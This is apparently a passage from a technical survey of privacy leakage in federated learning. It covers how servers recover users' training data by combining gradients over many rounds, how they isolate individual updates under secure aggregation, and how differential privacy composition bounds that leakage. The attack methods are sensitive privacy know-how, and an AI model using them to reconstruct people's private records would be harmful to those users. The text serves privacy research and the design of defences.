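The ceiling applies when every gradient comes from the same n records, and it can be higher with mini-batches. Suppose each step uses one record and the client sends every gradient. In a linear model without a bias term, a record's gradient is always a multiple of its features, so the server can recognise two gradients from the same record because they are parallel. After two epochs, it can usually solve for every record up to sign, using the method from the opening example. The server could never separate the records using full-batch gradients on the same data.

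For larger batches, the server could solve for individual records if it knew which records were in each batch and saw enough different combinations. Diana and colleagues assume much less and treat the variation from batch choice as random noise around the full gradient. Their bound on the error in θ* shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of exchanges, so the estimate keeps improving with more rounds instead of becoming exact after d + 1. The proof assumes that the models the server sends do not depend on the client's earlier batches. They acknowledge that this is only approximately true, and only when there are many clients.

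If a client trains on several different batches before replying, the server receives their combined effect. Li and colleagues show that the resulting equations have infinitely many solutions, because there are more unknowns than equations. But they count any symmetric matrix as a possible XᵀX for each batch, and few such matrices could come from records of zeros and ones. They leave open how much extra information would narrow the possibilities.

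No one has found a comparably simple limit for nonlinear models. Logistic regression applies a nonlinear function to each record's prediction before it enters the gradient, so rotating the records changes the gradient and two fixed summaries no longer describe the data. For neural networks, Diana and colleagues had no formula for combining rounds, and their passive attack used only the last model the client returned. A large network's first gradient may already contain enough equations to determine a small batch, so experiments on real attacks are needed to show whether more rounds help in practice.

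### Sums over changing groups of users

Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the users' updates. In a common design, each pair of users agrees on a random mask, which one adds to their update and the other subtracts, so the masks cancel in the sum. *Verifiable Secure Aggregation via Dual Servers with Linear Tags in Federated Learning* (2026) proves that, over many rounds of its version, the servers learn nothing beyond each round's sum, but the proof does not cover what those sums reveal together.

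If the same users take part in every round, the sum of their gradients is the gradient on their pooled data. So in linear regression, d + 1 sums determine the pooled XᵀX and Xᵀy. As Li and colleagues note, adding users has the same effect as enlarging the batch, and an attacker who recovers the records does not know whose they are.

When the group of users changes between rounds, the server can isolate one user's update by subtraction. Suppose users 1, 2 and 3 take part in round one and their updates, reduced to one number each, are 5, −2 and 4. The server receives only the sum, 7. In round two only users 1 and 2 take part. If their updates are still 5 and −2, the server receives 3, and the difference of 4 is user 3's update. If their updates have changed to 5.3 and −1.8, the server receives 3.5 and estimates 3.5 for user 3. The error of 0.5 is the change in the sum of the other two users'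 updates. The method works when updates change little between rounds, because training has nearly converged or because the server keeps sending out the same model.

No user has to be the only one missing from a round. If the pairs {1, 2}, {2, 3} and {1, 3} take part in turn, adding the first and third sums and subtracting the second gives twice user 1's update. In general the server has

S = P·U,

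where the rows of S are the sums, the rows of U are the users' updates, and P has a 1 wherever a user took part in a round. If the updates stay constant and P has as many independent rows as there are users, the server can solve for all of them.

*Securing Secure Aggregation* (Güler et al., 2021) analyses a server that picks K of N users at random each round. If both K and N − K are at least a fixed fraction of N, then N rounds are enough to reveal every user's model, except with a probability that falls exponentially as N grows. The theorem assumes that the users' models do not change at all between rounds.

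They also tested the method late in a real training run, without noise, on a small image network with 40 users, eight of whom took part in each round. From 40 rounds of sums, the server estimated each user's model with an average squared error of 0.17% of the model's squared length, which corresponds to an error of about 4% of its length. But late in training, the global model, which the server already has, may be that close to every user's model. The test therefore doesn't show how accurately the server can isolate what one user's data contributed.

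In linear regression, the model can change freely between rounds because user i's gradient has the form A_i·θ − b_i, where A_i and b_i stay the same if the user always trains on the same records. The server can solve for A_i and b_i instead of the updates, and N(d + 1) rounds are enough if the participants and models vary sufficiently.

### Attacks on a model that keeps changing

In *Gradient Disaggregation*, Lam, Wei and colleagues (2021) consider a server that does not know who took part in each round. If users repeat their updates exactly, each user's attendance, a column of zeros and ones, must be a combination of the columns of S. Many such columns can exist, so the attack also uses device statistics that show how many times each user took part in each block of ten rounds. With 10% of users in each round, the attack recovered the full attendance of 128 users from 256 rounds and of 1,024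 users from 2,048 rounds. It failed when there were fewer rounds than users.

Most of their experiments keep the model fixed, so a user who always trains on all their data sends the same gradient each time. A second copy alone would reveal nothing new. All the additional leakage comes from adding that gradient to different people's gradients at different steps.

When Lam and colleagues let the model train normally, the attack's success depended heavily on the training settings. They used 100 users, 200 rounds, 64 images per user, batches of eight and a learning rate of 0.001. They recovered all attendance records when users made one or two passes over their data per round, 30% with four passes and none with eight. At a learning rate of 0.01, the attack usually failed, although it had nearly always worked at that rate with a fixed model.

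*Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (Kerkouche, Ács and Fritz, 2023) describes an attack to find out which clients hold a particular record without recovering their whole updates. The attacker runs the server, follows the protocol and knows which clients take part. For each round, the attacker uses separate data to train a detector that turns an update into a single score for whether the record was present. The score is linear, so the score of a sum of updates is the sum of the clients' scores. The attacker then has to separate one number per client instead of thousands, and gives more weight to rounds in which the detector works well.

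Kerkouche and colleagues tested this on 50 clients, with ten taking part in each round and five holding the record. They measured success by the F1-score, which combines the share of flagged clients that hold the record with the share of holders that the attack finds. The score peaked at 79% and 86% in two of the membership experiments. The method needed about 100 rounds, or twice the number of clients, to stabilize. Accuracy fell with more clients and with larger local datasets, and some clients held only 25 images.

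An older method that recovers whole updates reached 83% by round 20 in one of these experiments and then declined quickly. It probably declined because it gave late rounds the same weight as early ones, even though a single record affects the gradient much less late in training.

For networks with a fully connected first layer, *SRATTA* (Marchand, Loeb and colleagues, 2023) recovers records from the aggregated models and identifies which ones came from the same client. Secure aggregation is supposed to prevent that kind of attribution.

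### Keeping users in fixed groups

So and colleagues propose a defence that controls which users take part together. The server divides the users into groups of T, and in each round either everyone in a group takes part or no one does. With eight users in pairs and four per round, for example, it chooses two of the pairs {1, 2}, {3, 4}, {5, 6} and {7, 8}. Users 1 and 2 then have equal weight in any combination of the sums, so the server can never isolate either of them, even if the users' updates never change. So and colleagues also prove that any selection scheme with this guarantee must group users in this way.

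The drawback is that one absent member rules out the whole group. If too few complete groups are online, the server skips the round. The table shows the effect with 120 users and 12 per round. The share of rounds that can run comes from So and colleagues' formula, assuming each user is offline 30% of the time. The accuracies come from their experiments on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, with users offline between 10% and 50% of the time. In the uneven split, each user's private images all had the same label. The row for T = 1 shows random selection that favours users who have taken part least.

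| Group size T | Possible sets of 12 users | Rounds that can run | Accuracy, even split | Accuracy, uneven split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | about 10¹⁶ | over 99.9% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| 3 | about 91,000 | over 99.9% | 64.8% | 47.2% |
| 4 | 4,060 | 98.6% | 65.0% | 47.0% |
| 6 | 190 | 70% | 65.0% | 46.4% |
| 12 | 10 | 13% | 55.7% | 37.7% |

Groups of three or four slow training very little here, while groups of 12 slow it badly. Grouping also only hides a user among the other members of their group. The server can still estimate each group's combined update, and it can isolate one member's update if the other members collude with the server.

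## Do real attacks recover more from several rounds than from one?

In linear regression, the server can work out in advance how many gradients it needs. Nobody has a comparable formula for neural networks, so the evidence comes from attacks that researchers have run. Most of them extend gradient matching, in which the attacker adjusts a guessed batch x′ until its gradient resembles the released one. With T gradients from the same batch, the attacker looks for a single x′ that matches all of them, each at the model where the client computed it:

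minimise Σ α_t·‖∇ℓ(θ(t), x′) − g(t)‖², summing over the T observed steps.

The weights α_t add up to one and let the attacker rely more on some steps than on others.

*Temporal Gradient Inversion Attacks with Robust Optimization* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2023) motivates using several rounds by counting equations. LeNet-5, a small image network, has about 50,000 parameters, so one gradient supplies about 50,000 equations. A batch of 128 CIFAR-10 images, each 32 × 32 pixels in three colours, has about 400,000 unknown pixel values. One gradient therefore can't determine the batch without other knowledge about the images, but eight gradients supply about as many equations as there are unknowns. This count is optimistic because a later gradient can repeat what earlier ones revealed, as the third gradient did for the two-parameter linear model.

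### Ten gradients instead of one

Li and colleagues assume a server that follows the protocol and sees each client's exact gradients, each computed from one batch. Their attack uses ten gradients that a client computed from the same batch at ten different models. It runs a separate 20-step search against each gradient, starting all ten searches from the same guess. It then merges the ten results into a new guess and repeats this cycle 300 times.

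Averaging the ten results works poorly because some of the searches fail. A nearly trained model has a gradient close to zero, and many wrong images fit it about as well as the right one. The attack therefore takes the median of each pixel. If five searches put a pixel's brightness at 0.49, 0.50, 0.51, 0.52 and 0.95, the mean is 0.59 but the median is 0.51. The median stays within the range of the good values as long as fewer than half of the searches fail. Li and colleagues also tried a trimmed mean, which drops extreme values before averaging, and Krum, which selects the candidate closest to its neighbours. All three methods gave better images than the plain mean.

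They measure image quality by the peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), in decibels. With pixel values between 0 and 1 it is

PSNR = 10·log₁₀(1 / mean squared error),

so an increase of 10 dB means a tenfold smaller squared error. The table gives the results for ImageNet photographs and ResNet-18, a network with 18 layers. DLG is the original gradient-matching attack. Robust merging with one gradient combines searches from different random starts. Inverting Gradients is a stronger attack by Geiping and colleagues, which compares the directions of gradients and favours smooth images.

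| Batch size | DLG, one gradient | One gradient, robust merging | Inverting Gradients, one gradient | Ten gradients, robust merging |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 13.4 dB | 16.5 dB | 20.9 dB | 24.9 dB |
| 8 | 13.0 dB | 13.6 dB | 17.7 dB | 22.2 dB |
| 16 | 12.9 dB | 13.1 dB | 15.4 dB | 19.4 dB |

At batch size 8, using ten gradients instead of one raises PSNR from 13.0 to 22.2 dB, which reduces the typical pixel error from 22% to 8% of the brightness range. Repeating the search on one gradient reaches only 13.6 dB, so most of the improvement must come from the additional gradients.

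DLG is a weak baseline, however. The gain over Inverting Gradients is 4.5 dB at batch size 8 and only 1.4 dB at batch size 128. But Inverting Gradients uses the fact that photographs are mostly smooth, and the ten-gradient attack in the table does not. When Li and colleagues added a smoothness term to their attack, it reached 24.9 dB on batches of 16 CIFAR-10 images, compared with 15.4 dB for Inverting Gradients with one gradient.

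In these results, the other nine gradients probably help mainly by guiding the search, rather than by adding equations. A single ResNet-18 gradient has about 11 million entries, and eight ImageNet photographs have about 1.2 million pixel values, so one gradient already gives roughly nine times as many equations as unknowns, though some are surely redundant. A wrong batch can fit one gradient well enough for the search to get stuck there, but it is less likely to fit ten gradients from different models. Searches with one gradient get stuck easily. On a six-layer network, adding normalisation layers reduced PSNR from 17.7 to 13.4 dB, and adding ReLU layers as well reduced it to 11.5 dB.

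More gradients made little difference when one gradient gave too few equations to determine the pixels. A batch of 128 MNIST digits has about twice as many pixels as a LeNet gradient has entries. For that batch, the best attack on one gradient reached 10.8 dB, and an attack on ten gradients reached 11.4 dB.

Li and colleagues also prove a bound on the reconstruction error, but it addresses the harm from bad gradients rather than the benefit of extra good ones. The proof assumes that the matching loss for each good gradient is strongly convex (bowl-shaped, with a single lowest point). Under that assumption, searching against any one good gradient would be enough to find the batch.

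For text, the attack searches over embeddings, the vectors of numbers that represent words, then replaces each vector it finds with the word whose embedding is nearest. Li and colleagues tested it on news items of about 30 words, using a small convolutional network. The table shows the share of words recovered from batches of eight items.

| Gradients | One convolution block | Three convolution blocks |
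|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78% | 31% |
| 5 | 87% | 41% |
| 10 | 92% | 61% |

With three blocks and about 240 words in the batch, the number of words recovered rises from roughly 75 to 146. Individual items don't always improve, though. In one of the best-case examples, the attack recovered an item about a stock split perfectly from a single gradient but got a word wrong with ten.

Extra gradients help most when an attack does only moderately well with one. With two news items and one convolution block, a single gradient was already enough to recover every word. When the exact attack by Shariati and Alambardar Meybodi recovers nearly a whole batch from one gradient, later rounds can add little. By contrast, Valadi and colleagues got no recognisable picture from one gradient for most of the modern image networks they attacked. ResNet-18 is much smaller than most of today's networks, so its results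 don't show whether ten gradients would be enough against them.

### Finding gradients from the same batch

The server sees a long series of gradients and has to work out which ones come from the same batch. Li and colleagues first infer the labels in each batch from the gradient of the network's last layer, with more than 97% accuracy. They then group gradients whose batches have the same labels, and compare the directions of the gradients within each group to tell the batches apart.

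The grouping was tested on 10,000 ImageNet images over five epochs. With 100 classes, it was correct at every batch size tested. With 10 classes, it was 76% correct for batches of 16, 88% for batches of 32 and 100% for batches of 64. Larger batches are easier to recognise because two of them are less likely to have the same combination of labels. The median is also robust to some mistakes, provided most of the gradients in a group belong together.

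The attack can work even when a client skips some rounds. In a simulation with 20 clients, each holding 100 CIFAR-10 images in batches of eight, PSNR was 24.4 dB when all the clients took part in every round and 21.8 dB when 10% took part in each round. With fewer clients per round, the server takes longer to collect ten gradients of the same batch.

The attack needs each batch to contain the same images in every epoch, but many training programs reshuffle the data between epochs. There are about 186 billion ways to choose eight images from 100, so a reshuffled batch will almost never recur exactly, and the attack won't have ten gradients from the same batch to combine.

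*AGIC* (Xu, Hong and colleagues, 2022) gets around this by matching individual images. The attack first roughly reconstructs every image from each epoch separately. It then pairs the most similar reconstructions across epochs, using inferred labels to rule out impossible pairs. Finally, it reconstructs each image again from all the gradients it contributed to, while allowing the rest of each batch to differ. For 1,000 CIFAR-100 images and two epochs, it paired 98% correctly at batch size 1 but only 71% at batch size 4. The pairing depends on recognisable rough reconstructions, so it is likely to become even harder in the larger batches where an attacker most needs the extra gradients.

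The gain from a second epoch was also modest. With one image per batch, gradients from the first epoch gave 20.4 dB and gradients from the second gave 19.1 dB. Using both gave 21.5 dB, which is 22% less squared error than the first epoch alone. Xu and colleagues gained far more by improving the attack on a single gradient. They gave the network's later layers more weight in the comparison and corrected for the zeros that ReLU produces. This attack reached 31.3 dB for single CIFAR-10 images on an untrained network, compared with 20.7 dB for an older attack.

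If training uses each image only once, an attacker has no second gradient from the same image to pair with the first, and later gradients can help recover that image only by exposing the other images in its batch.

### When part of the model stays private

In some systems, the attacker doesn't have the whole model. For example, a federated recommendation system may keep each user's embedding, a vector that represents their tastes, on the user's device. The server then has to guess both the embedding and the user's data, and many combinations can produce nearly the same gradient.

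*Twice the Gradient, Twice the Privacy Risk in Federated Learning* (Deng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) argues that existing attacks fail in this setting because they lack constraints. Its method, MGradInv, requires the reconstruction to match gradients from several training steps, which reduced the reconstruction error and kept the search from settling on wrong solutions. MGradInv resembles the two-step attack on matrix factorisation, but searches for a solution instead of calculating one.

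The gradients don't have to come from consecutive steps. Deng and colleagues still found a clear benefit when the steps were up to 230 apart, so a server that sees a user only occasionally can use the method too. Wider spacing may even help. If the model has hardly changed between two steps, the gradients are almost the same and the second adds little information. After many steps the model has changed more, although the private embedding may have changed too.

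The attack was most effective early in training and weakened as the model converged. *Enhancing Privacy of Spatiotemporal Federated Learning against Gradient Inversion Attacks* (2024) reports the same decline for attacks on location data. An attacker who waits for more rounds therefore gets more gradients, but the later ones tend to be less useful for reconstruction.

Li and colleagues reconstructed batches of eight CIFAR-10 images at 24.4 dB from the first ten gradients of ordinary training, and at 31.9 dB from the gradients of ten untrained models. They attribute the gap to early gradients containing more private information. The gap may reflect both the size of the gradients and the differences between models. Ten untrained models may differ more from one another than ten successive checkpoints do, which would make their gradients less repetitive.

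### Seeing only the sum of several steps

In federated averaging, a client takes several training steps on its own data and returns only the final model. With plain gradient descent, the server therefore learns only the sum of the gradients. Because this sum is computed from the separate gradients, it can't reveal more than they do, and it may reveal much less.

When training starts from zero with η = 0.01, a client whose record has features (3, 4) and target 10 computes gradients of (−30, −40) and then (−22.5, −30). A server that receives both can determine the record up to its sign. If the client returns only the model after both steps, the server can compute only the sum of the gradients, (−52.5, −70). A record with features (6, 8) and target 8.75 gives the same sum, because its first gradient is (−52.5, −70) and its second is zero. A continuous range of other records also gives this sum,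 so the server cannot tell which record the client used.

Xu and colleagues' results suggest how much separate gradients help in practice. When a client trained for four steps, each on a different CIFAR-10 image, and returned only the final model, their attack reached 16.2 dB. The same attack reached 31.3 dB when given the gradient from one image on the same type of untrained network. A server that received all four gradients could attack each image separately in this way. Training uses each image only once here, so the separate gradients help by keeping different images apart rather than by providing repeated views of the same one.

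To attack a sum of gradients, the server can try to replay the client's training on a guessed dataset and adjust the guess until the final model matches the client's. Song, Wang and Zuazua (2023) explain when this works in *Approximate and Weighted Data Reconstruction Attack in Federated Learning*. The server usually knows the learning rate and the number of epochs and batches, because it often sets them itself. If the client uses all its data at every step, the server can repeat the calculation exactly. It can also do so if the client makes one pass through several batches, because it can divide its guessed examples into batches in any order. If the client makes several passes and reshuffles between them, the server doesn't know which examples were together in later passes, so Song and colleagues estimate the intermediate models, which the server doesn't see, by interpolating between the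 first and the last.

Xu and colleagues use a simpler approximation. If the model barely changes during local training, the sum is close to one gradient on all the client's images at the starting model, and the server can attack it as if it came from a single large batch. They tested this with a learning rate of only 0.0001. For eight images, their attack took 6.7 minutes, while an attack that simulated all eight local steps took 33.2 minutes. Both attacks became less accurate when the client divided the same eight images among more steps.

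When local training runs longer, the server needs to account for how the model changes along the way. *A Path Integral Surrogate for Multi-Step Gradient Inversion in Federated Learning* (Ghosh and Bhattacharya, 2026) assumes that the hidden models lie near a smooth curve between the two models the server sees. The attack computes the guessed images' gradient at seven points on the curve, takes a weighted average, and compares its direction with that of the observed sum. It then adjusts both the images and the curve. Ghosh and Bhattacharya tested the attack on a small network without noise and compared it with several older attacks, including *NL-SME* (2025). The version of NL-SME they tested also uses a curve, but computes the gradient at only one point on it.

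| Attack on CIFAR-100 | 100 hidden steps | 250 hidden steps |
|---|---|---|
| Inverting Gradients, designed for one step | 15.0 dB | 12.3 dB |
| *NL-SME* as tested, one point on a curve | 25.8 dB | 20.3 dB |
| Seven points on a curve | 26.5 dB | 23.2 dB |

The older attack does badly largely because it compares the sum of 100 gradients with a single gradient at the starting model. Hiding the 100 individual steps offers much less protection once the attacker matches the right quantity. In this experiment, the clients made 20 passes through their data in those 100 steps, so every image contributed to the sum 20 times.

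Ghosh and Bhattacharya also tested whether a curve between the endpoints can stand in for the hidden steps. Using the true images, they measured the mismatch in direction, where zero is perfect agreement. After 100 steps, the best single model on the client's true path had a mismatch of 0.024. Averaging over only two points on a fitted curve reduced this to 0.008, even though the curve used none of the true intermediate models. The average direction of training is apparently easy to estimate from the endpoints, at least for a small network.

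More local steps can help some attacks. *Breaking the Privacy Promise* (2026) tested attacks on vision transformers in which clients train only a small set of added parameters. Each client had 16 private images and took between two and eight local steps. An attack that searches with a pre-trained image generator improved as the number of steps grew, while one without a generator became very slightly worse. With so few trainable parameters, one gradient provides little information about 16 images. A sum of gradients from several steps may be more useful because the model changes between steps.

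A server can also combine updates from several rounds. Xu and colleagues tested this on clients that took four local steps with two images per step. Their attack reached 15.7 dB with one returned update and 16.7 dB with a matching update from the next epoch added. They assumed the server knew which updates came from the same images.

### Gaussian noise

Li and colleagues also added Gaussian noise to the gradients, and their ten-gradient attack still produced better images than attacks using one gradient. But they did not clip the gradients first, so the noise has no corresponding ε and the test is weak evidence about DP-SGD.

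DP-SGD would make reconstruction much harder, as a rough calculation shows. It clips each example's gradient to a length of at most C, then adds noise with standard deviation σC to each coordinate of the sum. For a network with 11 million parameters and σ = 1, the noise vector is about 3,300C long, while the sum of eight clipped gradients is at most 8C long. The noise is therefore about 400 times as long as the signal. Even if the true gradient were the same each time, averaging ten releases would shorten the noise by a factor of only about 3.2, leaving it about 130 times as long as the signal.

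To reconstruct training data, an attacker has to find a signal spread over very many directions. For membership inference, only the noise along the candidate's gradient matters, and its standard deviation is σC however many parameters the network has.

### Membership inference over several rounds

In each round, the attacker scores a candidate example by comparing the direction of its gradient with that of the released gradient. Other examples in the batch also affect the score, so one round may give only weak evidence.

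Suppose a candidate that is a member takes part in every round and raises the score by half a standard deviation each time. An attacker who accepts 5% false positives then identifies 13% of members from one round. If the other influences on the score are independent between rounds, averaging T scores keeps the same increase but divides the standard deviation by √T. After 16 rounds, the increase is two standard deviations of the averaged score, and the attacker identifies 64% of members.

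In practice the scores are often correlated, because the same client's other examples affect all of them. If the correlation between any two rounds is ρ, the separation after T rounds is

d_T = d·√(T / (1 + (T − 1)·ρ)),

where d is the separation from one round. As T grows, this approaches d/√ρ. With d = 0.5 and ρ = 0.25 it never exceeds one standard deviation, so the attacker identifies at most 26% of members by averaging, however many rounds they observe. More sophisticated attacks can do better if they estimate and remove what the rounds have in common.

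*Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2019) brought this kind of attack to federated learning. The attacker records a candidate's gradients, loss and network outputs at several epochs, and trains a separate neural network to combine them into one prediction. FedMIA (Zhu et al., 2025) also combines evidence from many rounds, but it uses the other clients' updates to estimate what scores to expect if the candidate is not in the target client's data. Comparing the target's updates with these addresses part of the correlation problem, because a candidate that resembles everyone's data will also get a high score from the other clients.

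## How does the leakage of many noisy gradients add up?

Suppose training has nearly converged, so the gradient barely changes between steps, and the trainer adds fresh Gaussian noise to each release. Averaging T releases divides the noise's standard deviation by √T. With a noise multiplier of σ = 10, an attacker needs 100 releases to reduce the noise in the direction of an example's gradient to the size of the largest contribution that example can make.

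Earlier in training the gradient changes from step to step, but an attacker who knows all the other examples can still average measurements across steps. At each step, they subtract the other examples' gradients and measure how far the remainder points in the direction of the candidate's gradient, which they can recompute as it changes.

### Adding up ε

The simplest composition rule adds up the privacy losses. If step t is ε_t-differentially private with δ = 0, the transcript is (ε₁ + … + ε_T)-differentially private. When the steps are independent, the probability of a sequence of outputs is the product of the individual outputs' probabilities. Changing one example multiplies each factor by at most e^(ε_t), so it multiplies the product by at most e^(ε₁ + … + ε_T).

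Steinke (2022), in *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling*, shows that no better rule exists for δ = 0. His example releases k counts with Laplace noise, and the bound is reached only when all k noise values are positive. This has probability 2^(−k), or less than one in 10³⁰ for 100 releases. A small δ lets the analysis ignore such events, which leads to the advanced composition theorem:

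ε = ½·Σ ε_t² + √(2·ln(1/δ)·Σ ε_t²).

The improvement comes from the log-likelihood ratio, the logarithm of how many times more probable an output is with the example than without it. At each step this ratio lies between −ε_t and ε_t, but its average is at most ε_t²/2. Over many steps, the fluctuations around the average partly cancel. For releases with ε = 0.1 each and δ = 10⁻⁶, the two rules give the following totals.

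| Releases | Basic composition | Advanced composition |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.8 |
| 1,000 | 100 | 21.6 |

Basic composition is better for runs of up to about 30 releases, and advanced composition is better for longer runs. Both rules use only the ε of each step, not the shape of the noise. DP-SGD uses Gaussian noise, for which there is an exact answer.

### The exact rule for Gaussian noise

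Assume that the trainer releases every noisy gradient, uses the example at every step, and keeps σ constant. Assume also that the example's clipped gradient always has the full length C, and measure lengths in units of C. After subtracting the other examples' gradients, the attacker has one number y_t per step. It comes from a bell curve with standard deviation σ, centred on 1 if the example is in the data and on 0 if it isn't. The log-likelihood ratio is

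ln [p(y_t | present) / p(y_t | absent)] = (y_t − ½)/σ².

This ratio also follows a bell curve. Its mean is 1/(2σ²) if the example is present and −1/(2σ²) if it is absent, and its variance is 1/σ² in both cases. Over T steps the ratios add up, and so do their means and variances. The two possible means of the total are therefore T/σ² apart, and its standard deviation is √T/σ. Dividing one by the other gives the separation in standard deviations:

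μ = √T/σ.

By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no test does better than comparing this total with a threshold. The attacker must therefore tell apart two bell curves whose centers are μ standard deviations apart. Dong, Roth and Su (2019), in *Gaussian Differential Privacy*, call this guarantee μ-GDP. If the noise differs between steps, the separations μ₁, …, μ_T for the individual steps combine as μ = √(μ₁² + … + μ_T²). The paper also proves that, for other kinds of noise, the total leakage of many releases approaches this Gaussian form when each release leaks little.

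### Choosing each query after seeing earlier answers

Because each gradient depends on earlier releases, an attacker who controls the server might be able to use early gradients to choose models that make later gradients more revealing.

Brown and Provan show why letting the second query depend on the first answer does not raise the bound for basic composition. The probability of seeing answer y and then answer z is the probability of y times the probability of z given y. Once y is fixed, the second query is fixed too, and changing one example multiplies the probability of z given y by at most e^ε. This holds for every y, so it doesn't matter which query the first answer led to.

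For Gaussian noise, post-processing gives a similar argument. Give someone who knows all the other examples T independent numbers, each with standard deviation σ and mean 1 if the candidate is in the data or 0 if it isn't. From these numbers, they can produce a complete DP-SGD transcript without any further access to the data:

1. At the current model, compute the candidate's clipped gradient and its length c, which is at most 1.
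2. Multiply the next number by c and add Gaussian noise with variance σ²(1 − c²). The result has mean c or 0 and standard deviation σ.
3. Use it as the component along the candidate's gradient, add fresh noise in all other directions, and add the other examples' gradients.
4. Update the model, by any rule, and repeat.

Each pass produces a noisy gradient with exactly the distribution it would have under DP-SGD. The transcript is therefore post-processing of T numbers whose distributions were fixed in advance. The average of these numbers contains all their information about the candidate and has standard deviation σ/√T, so the transcript's separation is at most √T/σ. T releases with noise multiplier σ therefore leak at most as much about an example as one release with noise multiplier σ/√T.

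### What happens at σ = 10

The largest possible difference between the attacker's true-positive and false-positive rates is 2Φ(μ/2) − 1, where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x. The table gives this difference when training uses the example at every step, along with the exact ε for δ = 10⁻⁵.

| Steps T | σ | μ | Largest difference | ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.34 |
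| 100 | 10 | 1 | 38% | 4.4 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 10 | almost 100% | 92 |
| 100 | 100 | 0.1 | 4% | 0.34 |

Dong and colleagues describe μ = 1 as borderline private and μ = 3 as basically non-private. At σ = 10, training reaches μ = 3 after 900 steps. Basic composition would overstate the privacy loss. For 100 steps, it gives ε = 34, while the exact value is ε = 4.4 at a δ 100 times smaller.

In the last row, the trainer runs 100 steps but raises σ to 100, which gives the same guarantee as a single release at σ = 10. A longer transcript leaks more if the noise per step stays the same, but the trainer can keep the total leakage constant by increasing σ in proportion to √T, which makes the updates noisier. Brown and Provan set the noise by basic composition, which requires more than a hundredfold increase for 100 steps, whereas the exact rule requires only a tenfold increase.

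### Choosing the noise along the way

The exact rule also covers a trainer who decides how much noise to add after seeing earlier results. A privacy filter enforces a budget by stopping training before the total exceeds it. For Gaussian noise and an example used at every step, the filter adds up 1/σ_t² and stops training before the sum exceeds μ². *Privacy Filters are Captured by Residues* (Regehr, Hu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the guarantee is the same as if the trainer had fixed all the noise levels in advance.

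The same approach can fail when each step uses a random batch. Tran, Koskela and colleagues (2026), in *f-Differential Privacy Filters*, construct a case in which a trainer takes one step and then chooses between two continuations. One has two moderately noisy steps, and the other has a very noisy step and a nearly noiseless one. Neither continuation reveals more than the other at every false-positive rate. A trainer who chooses between them based on the first step's output can produce a transcript that is easier to attack than one from either fixed plan. The filter doesn't detect this because it checks only the plan the trainer followed.

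Regehr and colleagues show that, with an (ε, δ) budget, the true privacy parameters exceed the intended ones by a factor that grows only polylogarithmically with the number of steps, 1/ε, and 1/δ. Filters based on Rényi divergence, a coarser measure of leakage, remain valid under this kind of choice.

### Random batches

DP-SGD's way of drawing batches, in which each example takes part independently with probability q, is called Poisson sampling. If the attacker doesn't know who is in the batch, one noisy gradient reveals less about any particular example. Tran and colleagues give the exact trade-off for detecting a present example in one step:

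TPR = (1 − q)·FPR + q·TPR_full,

where TPR_full is the true-positive rate at the same false-positive rate if the example is certain to take part. At σ = 1 and a false-positive rate of 5%, TPR_full is 26%. With q = 1%, the attacker detects only 5.2% of members, barely more than by guessing.

Over many steps, an example adds qC to the noisy sum on average, and the noise has standard deviation σC. The total contribution is about TqC and the total noise about √T·σC, so

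μ ≈ q·√T/σ.

This approximation is good when σ is well above 1, q is small and there are many steps. With σ = 10 and q = 1%, it gives μ = 0.1 after 10,000 steps, the same as for one step that is certain to use the example. About 100 of the 10,000 steps use the example. An attacker who knew which ones could ignore the rest and reach μ = √100/10 = 1. Keeping the batches secret therefore reduces μ tenfold in this case.

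A federated server that selects the clients for each round knows when each client takes part. Random selection therefore doesn't provide this reduction in leakage against that server, but it still helps against someone who sees only the noisy sums and not the list of participants.

The benefit is smaller when σ is low, because a single appearance of the example can stand out from the noise. Tran and colleagues also warn that Gaussian approximations tend to understate the privacy loss at realistic sampling rates. In practice, trainers use a privacy accountant, software that numerically computes the combined privacy loss over all the steps.

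### Different accountants, different bounds

Some accountants track the full distribution of the log-likelihood ratio, while others track only its Rényi divergences, which summarise the distribution by certain averages. Researchers call the first kind lossless and usually consider it more accurate. Bok (2026), in *Can Rényi Accountants Beat Lossless Accountants for DP-SGD?*, found an exception for the case where each step draws a new batch of fixed size and neighbouring datasets differ in one substituted example.

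Privacy accounting starts from a worst-case pair of output distributions for one step. In this setting, lossless accounting requires a single pair that covers every threshold. That pair combines two different worst cases, so the resulting bound gets looser as the steps accumulate. Rényi accounting can use a less pessimistic pair because the pair has to satisfy only one condition at a time.

In Bok's comparisons, lossless accountants often gave a lower ε than the new Rényi accountant for short runs, but the Rényi accountant often gave the lower ε for longer ones. For very many steps with small batches and σ = 2, Bok's formulas imply that the lossless bound corresponds to a μ about 17% larger than the Rényi bound does. Converting the Rényi bound to ε and δ loses part of this advantage. The choice of accountant doesn't change the true leakage, so part of a reported ε may reflect the method of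 calculation.

### Shuffled batches

Most training programs shuffle the dataset, split it into equal-sized batches and go through them in order, instead of using Poisson sampling. Many developers nevertheless report the ε calculated for Poisson sampling. In *How Private are DP-SGD Implementations?*, Chua, Ghazi and colleagues (2024) compared the privacy guarantees of shuffling and Poisson sampling for one epoch of 10,000 steps, with all noisy gradients released and δ = 10⁻⁶.

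| σ | ε with Poisson sampling | ε with shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | below 1.96 | above 10.99 |
| 1.3 | below 0.031 | above 0.26 |

At σ = 0.5, shuffling gives almost no benefit over a fixed, publicly known order (ε ≈ 11.0), because the other examples can reveal which batch contains the target. Chua and colleagues compare the dataset with one in which a blank record replaces the target. Suppose a batch has 100 places and, in some coordinate, the target contributes +1, the blank record contributes 0, and every other example contributes −1.

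The gradients in most batches sum to −100. The batch with the target sums to −98, and with the blank record instead it would sum to −99. Either way that batch has a higher sum than the others, so an unusually high release probably comes from it. The attacker can then test whether it contains the target or the blank. With Poisson sampling, a blank record doesn't change its batch's sum, because it doesn't take another example's place.

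For large enough ε, though, shuffling has a smaller δ than Poisson sampling. This is because shuffling uses each example exactly once per epoch, while Poisson sampling sometimes uses an example several times.

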